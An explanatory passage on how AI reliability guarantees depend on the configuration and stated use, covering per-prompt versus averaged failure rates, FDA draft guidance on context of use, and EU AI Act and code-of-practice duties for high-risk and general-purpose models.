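Many companies will want several configurations of an assistant, such as different prompts for different countries. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) explains that a valid guarantee could then mean one that holds for a single fixed configuration or one that holds only on average over a mixture. For instance, if the assistant never fails with a prompt used in 99 percent of sessions and fails 100 times per million with the prompt used in the rest, the average failure rate is one in a million, but customers who get the second prompt face a rate a hundred times higher. If a claim holds for each configuration separately, it also holds for every mixture. A bank with three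 approved prompts can therefore test each one without predicting how often each will be used.

### Official guidance on intended use

Some regulators already tie evidence to a stated use. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI models that produce information for its decisions about drugs. Under the draft, a company first defines the model's "context of use", its role in answering a particular question, then gathers evidence that the model is credible in that context. That evidence doesn't automatically carry over to another context.

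The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the similar idea of an intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act calls for tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit this purpose. Providers also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they can't exclude every difficult input by defining the purpose narrowly.

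The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which by definition can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must document these models and inform the companies that build on them. If a model has "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, its provider must also evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks found. None of these duties requires a failure rate for a particular use.

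The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, asks companies to define levels of risk mainly by a model's capabilities. Evaluators can establish a dangerous capability by getting the model to display it once under favourable conditions, which requires no input distribution. Another company that then builds the model into software for ranking job applicants has to test the software for that purpose.
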